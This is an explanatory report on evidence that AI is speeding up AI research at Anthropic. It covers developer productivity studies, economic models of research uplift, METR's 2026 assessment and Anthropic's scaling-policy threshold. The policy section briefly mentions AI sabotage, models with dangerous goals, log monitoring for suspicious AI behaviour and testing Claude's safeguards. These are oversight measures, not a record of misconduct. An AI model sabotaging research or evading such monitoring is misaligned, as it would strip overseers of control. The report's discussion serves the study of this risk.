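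He and colleagues credit AI with only part of this increase. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used AI, and subtracted changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most motivated may have used it most.

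The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the data don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

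The gain shrinks further between writing code and delivering a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

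| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3x |

Measured by lines of code alone, these developers became 17 times as productive, but their commits rose by 180% and their releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages, in which people still have to decide which code changes belong together, review them and prepare them for users.

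The 30% figure would understate the gain if each release now contained more improvements than before, but use of the resulting software doesn't suggest that it does. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, including the code AI developers use to train models.

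### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

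Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefits from fewer errors, but it is unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it didn't gain four years of research.

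Anthropic also asked 130 research employees in March 2026 how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The staff estimates from the autumn were around twelvefold. The March question was better than one about speed in general because it referred to projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes gains like the academic's website if respondents kept to the wording.

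In September 2026, Anthropic added an automation index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on Claude's judgment of its own work. The index is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude took over a quarter of the work and did it as fast as people had, the index would rise by 25 points, but the company would gain only the time its staff could spend on something else.

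Naam reads the results of OpenAI's internal research tasks as flat, which fits the 80% horizon but not the doubled success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The time the models save depends on how quickly a researcher can spot a failed attempt. If checking each attempt takes an hour, a researcher using a tool that fails on half its attempts spends two hours checking for every three-hour task the tool completes.

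### When only part of the job gets faster

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Claude now does this task far better than people, but the task comes with a goal and a measure of success. Researchers also have to choose the question, wait for results and decide whether to believe them.

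If coding takes up a share *c* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c/s)

The parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up, which engineers call Amdahl's law. For a researcher who spends half the week coding, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast, and coding eight times as fast makes it 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain. The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's index. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken 26% of staff time and now took none, everything else would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast.

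The formula assumes that every research result needs as much coding as before, but researchers may be able to change the mix of tasks. When code takes less effort to write, they can build a tool that makes an experiment easier to interpret, or test five variants of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. Both use more code to save other kinds of work, so the total speedup can exceed a factor of two.

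Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output suggests that its mix of coding and other work has changed. If coding had been half the job and every result still needed the same amount of code, code output could at most have doubled, along with the number of results. Either the company's researchers have found good uses for the extra code, or much of it contributes little.

### Labor and experiment compute

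Research also needs computing power, which AI coding tools don't supply. Economists often describe production from two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas form:

research output = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

Labor here means the amount of work researchers get done, and compute means the computing power they have for experiments. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is one half, doubling labor alone multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and quadrupling labor alone doubles output.

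This form has no ceiling, unlike the fixed mix. Each further doubling of labor multiplies the result by another 1.4. The form assumes that people can always make up for scarce compute to some degree, for example by planning experiments more carefully. If experiments are a hard limit, it will overstate what faster researchers can achieve, and the error will grow as they get faster.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the form to work out what a fourfold gain at Anthropic would mean. He treated it as a fourfold serial labor acceleration, as if every employee worked four times as fast, and set *a* at 0.55. Progress in research methods would then go 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect:

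⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

Quadrupling labor would therefore make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the table shows the results of his formula across that range.

| Labor exponent | Progress in methods with 4x labor | Overall AI progress with 4x labor | Labor gain needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
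| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

So the same fourfold gain could raise the pace by a third or more than double it. Studies of individual programmers can't narrow this range because they don't measure how much research depends on experiments.

Greenblatt doubted that the gain was fourfold. Anthropic had said little about how it ran the survey, and he thought well-informed employees believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55, which by his formula would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If he had believed the gain was fourfold, he would have shortened his median forecast for AI that can take over coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

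He also objected to Anthropic's claim that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. In his model, this would require a labor exponent of about 0.25, which is below his plausible range. He allowed that Anthropic might mean only that the survey answers would have to reach 40, not that people would really be 40 times as fast.

### What eight times the code implies

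Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from merged code instead of the survey. He used the Cobb-Douglas form for a single researcher, with code as one input and all other work as the other. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, code output has risen eightfold and other work hasn't sped up at all, then:

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa means how much faster a researcher does the whole job, which Greenblatt estimated at 1.55. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025 and that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research.

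His figure of one half for the share of time spent coding is a rough median of what people he asked found reasonable, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If coding took a third of the time, the uplift would be 8^(1/3), or 2, and at a quarter it would be 1.7. The calculation also leaves out any help with reading, planning and analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

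Kwa found that the result depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when inputs must be used in a fixed mix and 1 in a Cobb-Douglas production function. The table shows, for three elasticities, what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Overall uplift |
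|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else, so they need an extremely large coding speedup to produce eight times as much code. When code is a good replacement, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

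Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they would require enormous coding speedups. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production. In Kwa's formula, that would mean coding about 270 times as fast and spending less than 2% of the week on it. The two studies define the elasticity over different kinds of work, so AI research may be more flexible than commercial software. But if AI research is about as inflexible, much of Anthropic's additional code must be worth less than Kwa's calculation assumes.

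AI could also speed up routine code more than important code. When Kwa modeled this with a much smaller speedup for important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-assisted code may also be longer. In the 2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and the tasks done with AI added roughly 1.8 times as many lines, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, adjusting for length reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

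He doubts that length explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI-written code didn't become three times as wordy in half a year. This is a good argument about length, but it doesn't rule out that much of the added code was barely worth writing. If AI made code 1.5 times as long and half of it was nearly worthless, useful output would be 2.7 times the old level and the uplift would be about 1.6.

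Kwa settled on an uplift of around 2.5 but noted that others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's lower guess was for Mythos Preview in the spring, so part of the difference may come from the tools improving, and researchers getting more practice with them, over a few months. Under Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's figure would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.2 times for Greenblatt's own.

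## METR's 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers range from about 1.5x to 12x, and outsiders can't narrow that range without data on the company's experiments, computing power and unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic showed METR such data. METR wanted to learn whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to end it.

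### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the team had four researchers, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time jobs. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

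METR saw much of the data that other researchers have had to estimate from outside. According to excerpts that thezvi quotes, this included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, and the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also saw headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which teams estimated their own uplift. About 15 interviews with key staff covered agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work, so the assessment was not entirely the work of outsiders.

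In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes about 6.3 months, with a range of 4.3 to 8 months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

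*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. These points aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's, because the two indices draw on different sets of results.

The confidence interval covers random error within one method of analysis, but the method itself could be wrong. METR therefore repeated the calculation with other statistical techniques, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version showed progress at about twice the old pace. But Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x, so at least one defensible analysis found almost no acceleration.

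METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result. Team members disagreed with one another, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate.

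Before the assessment, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because further improvements get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. METR's change of mind is some evidence that the data were strong, but readers can't examine most of the data that persuaded it.

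### What three unreleased models add

thezvi thinks the past year's scores for Anthropic's public models, taken alone, can also validly be read as showing one jump in capability, with the Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Larger training runs tend to bring such jumps, and Mythos came from a much larger run than its predecessors.

Three hypothetical laboratories illustrate why later data matter. Each had been gaining 15 points a year. The first gets a one-off jump of 7 points in month 6 and otherwise keeps its old pace. The second doubles its pace at the start. The third gets the same jump as the first and then improves at 1.63 times its old pace.

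| Month | Jump only | Double pace | Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, after any jump | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 20.6 |
| 12 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |

Right after the jump, the two laboratories' scores differ by half a point, which is too little to measure. By month 12, the first laboratory scores eight points lower than the second, and a jump alone no longer fits the second laboratory's scores.

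The later data come from Anthropic's unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training the models codenamed Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. They score well above the line that a single jump would predict, though they change the measured ratio less than the shape of the curve. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had already given a speed-up of 1.7x, and according to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models.

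The three models may add less information than three independent models would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks' progress at the new rate. dprkay infers that each was built from the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. If so, the evidence against a one-off jump comes mostly from the last one or two points on the chart.

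There can also be both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay found that a step at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also allowed for a jump and got about 1.4x. Both estimates are within the range METR said would not surprise it, but they lead to different expectations for the next year. The third laboratory in the table gained 26.7 points in 12 months, or nearly 1.8 years of progress at its old rate. Without another jump, it would gain only 24.5 the following year.

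### Catching up with other developers

METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when it included models from all developers, not just Anthropic. One possible reason is that Anthropic had fallen behind and was catching up, in which case part of its speed-up would end once it caught up. Another is that competitors had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Their scores would then exaggerate how fast AI was improving before October 2025, and 1.4x would be too low.

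*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, develops the catch-up explanation. It attributes the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 to OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first and then led the field. Anthropic's scores show no such change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. The thread also finds this bend in the public ECI, without any internal models. On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. Anthropic's bend could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year late.

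This explanation accounts for the size of the bend and for why the ECI shows only one doubling of the industry's pace. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025 but matter less now. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. However, its duration is weak evidence against those causes, because the acceleration of 2024 has lasted two years on the ECI even though AI tools were too limited to have started it.

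According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced. Public scores can show whether Anthropic's pace changed relative to its competitors', but not what its researchers were doing differently. METR had evidence on that question that nostalgebraist lacked.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

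METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This finding doesn't refute Ord's objection, because a company whose compute is growing at the usual rate can still concentrate it on one unusually large training run.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI would therefore multiply the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2) rather than by two.

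Readers can see only part of the evidence for this figure. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one said promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." An assistant could plausibly speed up research this way without directing it, provided the ideas take little time and compute to test. METR heard that most of the gain came from such assistance, though it also saw early signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own.

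The timing also fits, since the bend begins in October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But the bend may have come too soon for Claude to explain it fully. dprkay would expect a fairly long delay before a useful model affects later ones, because researchers need time to adopt the tool, make discoveries with it and train a new model that uses them. The close timing therefore supports METR's view that something else helped start the acceleration.

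### Where METR could be wrong

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its text. METR may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because automating more research tasks would increase the pace again. AECI scores have also sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, models' test scores have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to help solve famous open problems.

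METR may have overestimated the acceleration, or AI's part in it, by giving too little weight to other causes of Anthropic's progress. The AECI also favors tasks whose results are easy to verify. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, its present 29 would be a 1.45x acceleration, though evaluators would still have to keep up with 29 points a year.

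### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, though METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing material is hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

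The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow further progress, so readers can't check the claims that go furthest beyond the AECI chart. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outside economists can redraw the trend line, but they can't test whether algorithmic efficiency rose faster in the areas where researchers used AI most. That test would give much better evidence about the cause of the acceleration.

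Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but that the size of the gain was hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish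 its own analysis in the following weeks.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for descriptions of particular methods. A growth rate, or the share of progress that came from one stage of training, would tell a competitor much less about how to achieve the same progress. Outside readers can't judge how much of the missing material described methods and how much consisted of figures like these.

Critics disagree about how to treat a conclusion when evidence for it has been redacted. One skeptic wrote that the report "is missing too much," according to Mother Jones, which adds that METR's access depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defended METR against Ord, arguing that the test scores were never its main evidence, only the part that Anthropic left in. METR says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers who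 trust METR's judgment therefore have a reason to give its estimate more weight than the AECI chart alone would justify, though other readers have no new evidence to examine.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Evidence of fast progress might please investors, but it strengthens the case for regulation and for costly safety measures under the company's own policy, so it isn't clear whether such evidence would help or hurt Anthropic financially.

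### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

She starts from effective compute. Training compute didn't speed up, so better methods must supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply a share *s* of progress and overall progress is now *g* times as fast, the pace at which methods improve must have risen by a factor *m*:

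m = 1 + (g − 1) ÷ s

For a doubling, *m* is 2.5 if methods accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they accounted for half. Cotra also gives figures of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She next assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, which makes the labor exponent one half in the Cobb-Douglas form. With compute unchanged, labor has to rise by a factor of *m* squared, so Cotra gets a gain of roughly four to nine times. The table applies the same two steps to other values of *g*, including the ends of METR's range and Ord's 1.4x.

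| Overall progress with AI | Labor gain if methods supplied two-thirds of progress | Labor gain if methods supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 2.6x | 3.2x |
| 2x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 3x | 16x | 25x |

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Suppose, leaving compute aside, that it had to double its labor every year to keep up its old pace. At twice that pace, it has to double its labor every six months. Hiring still provides one doubling a year, so AI has to provide the second. An uplift that starts at 6.3x must then reach about 9x after six months and 12.5x after a year to keep progress from slowing. Cotra uses similar reasoning, without estimating how fast ideas get harder to find, to raise her estimate to about 10x. She stresses that the true figure could be much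 higher or lower.

Her tenfold gain is a serial labor acceleration, which means it is equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

The calculation depends most on how much of the doubling AI caused. If AI caused 80% of it, which is METR's figure, and methods supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, the initial labor gain falls from 6.3x to about 3.7x. A labor exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would lower it further, to about 2.5x. That matches the uplift Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output, so the acceleration doesn't require a tenfold gain.

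Cotra finds it striking that her 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's employees reported. But the employees' figure came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave it little weight because people answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's work is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR had earlier cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A few months before, staff had reported a gain of 6x with Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, going from 6x to 12x would have raised the overall pace from about 2.1 to 2.9 times its old level within months. Either progress sped up sharply over the summer, or ideas got harder to find almost as fast as the tools improved, or the employees overestimated the change. There are too few published scores to tell which, but participants in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools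 did overestimate their gains.

### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

If AI doubles the pace of research, the pace could then hold steady, or the acceleration could compound. Cotra considers compounding a reasonable default expectation, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) within a year.

Such short forecasts can result from a speed-up that keeps rising. A round here means two years of progress at the old pace. If Anthropic has just completed one round in 12 months, the next rounds could take six months, three months and then six weeks in Rodriguez's example of a rising speed-up. The table compares this with less extreme cases.

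| Length of each round compared with the last | First four rounds, in months | Total length of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| 90% | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 | 10 years |
| Equal | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 110% | 12, 13.2, 14.5, 16.0 | No limit |

If every round takes half as long as the last, all the rounds after the first fit into one year. The pattern would break before then, since no laboratory can complete infinitely many rounds, but four rounds would bring eight years of progress in less than two years.

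Which row applies depends on a contest between better tools and harder problems:

next round = this round × (increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed)

Suppose each round of research takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If better AI also makes research 1.5 times as fast each round, the rounds stay equally long, and progress remains fast but doesn't accelerate. For each round to take half as long as the one before, AI has to triple the speed of research every round. If labor and compute are equally important and compute is fixed, that requires a ninefold gain in labor each round. Hiring and new data centers reduce the gain needed, but shorter rounds leave less time for either.

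The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to keep acceleration going by themselves. This doesn't contradict METR's finding two months later, because AI can make research much faster without making each round of research shorter than the last. The published AECI trend doesn't show whether the rounds are getting shorter. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores after the bend as roughly a straight line, which is what rounds of equal length would produce, but a year of noisy scores could easily hide a gentle upward curve.

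METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its picture of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't rule out limits on acceleration, since a shortage can keep progress from speeding up without stopping it, as a fixed supply of compute does in Cotra's own calculation.

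Naam doubts the fast forecasts because he found a widening gap between what benchmark trends predict and what models achieve in real research work at OpenAI and Google. If AI improves quickly at tasks with clear goals and slowly at the rest, people will spend a growing share of their time on the rest, and each new model will speed them up less than the one before. Amdahl's law describes the same effect within a single job.

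Naam uses little evidence from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparably detailed data. His evidence also concerns tasks that a model does alone, while METR found that Anthropic gains mainly from models assisting people, which requires less reliability. Naam and METR could therefore both be right about the present. They differ more about the future, since the shortest rounds in the table would leave people little time to direct or check the work, and models would need the reliability that Naam finds missing.

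The assessment still changed many forecasts. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years, and Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three. These revisions shouldn't count as separate evidence, because they largely respond to the same assessment. Mother Jones reports that even people who worry about such outcomes usually think the extreme dangers are a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a great deal. In the table, the remaining time is one year if each round takes half as long as the one before, but nine years if each takes 90% as long.

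## Anthropic's safety threshold for accelerated research

A doubling of the pace of progress has consequences under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a voluntary policy that ties safety measures to what the company's models can do. Since October 2024, the RSP has included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because Anthropic feared that models could advance faster than it could evaluate them.

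### Two years of progress in one

The version in force since July 8, 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
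- That rate is double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means one year brings as much progress as two years did at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, for the reasons Cotra gives. Anthropic clarified in April that the test concerns overall progress, because readers could have taken the February wording to mean productivity.

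The table applies the test to four invented cases, with rates in points a year on some capability index.

| Case | Fastest past rate without much AI help | Rate expected now without AI | Actual rate | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 15 | 15 | 30 | Yes, if further acceleration is likely |
| Hiring and new chips double the pace | 15 | 30 | 30 | No |
| An earlier period was faster | 20 | 15 | 30 | No |
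| AI makes up for a slowdown | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | No |

Anthropic reworded the test in July to rule out the last case. In that case, AI doubles the pace of research compared with having no AI, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that whatever is slowing research could keep offsetting AI's help, so the trend might continue. The company would still depend on AI for half its progress, which could be dangerous if the AI were untrustworthy, but the RSP covers sabotage by AI systems under a separate threshold. Anthropic wants the accelerated research threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

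The baseline has to span at least three generations of models, so one unusually large jump can't determine it. The policy gives no minimum length for the faster period.

### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development by the time its models reach this threshold, and to have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. It also plans to do ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and to regularly assess Claude's behavior and internal workings. Its own testers should become better at getting around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic would report publicly on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

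Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also address the same risk from the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

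Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to a delay in only two cases: if it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor near the threshold can show that the risk is contained and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Reaching the threshold therefore doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down.

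Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must have an outsider review it. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and can't have a financial interest in the company.

### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that section in May and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the second way of reaching the threshold, the one that mattered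 later in the year, in which AI speeds up AI research substantially before it can do all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 had found the model incapable of such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. This evidence came after people were using the model, and METR advised Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers changes that Anthropic planned to make and reaches the same verdict on the evidence.

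### Less than two, or 1.97

Anthropic published its second report, *Risk Report* (2026), in mid-August. It covers models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. Anthropic's best tests based on individual tasks had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model was far from the threshold.

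Once those tests were exhausted, estimates of speed became more important. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner quotes the company as writing that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but thought it was a key reason the faster pace had lasted.

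METR checked these claims against a private version of the report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration." METR calculated from figures in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

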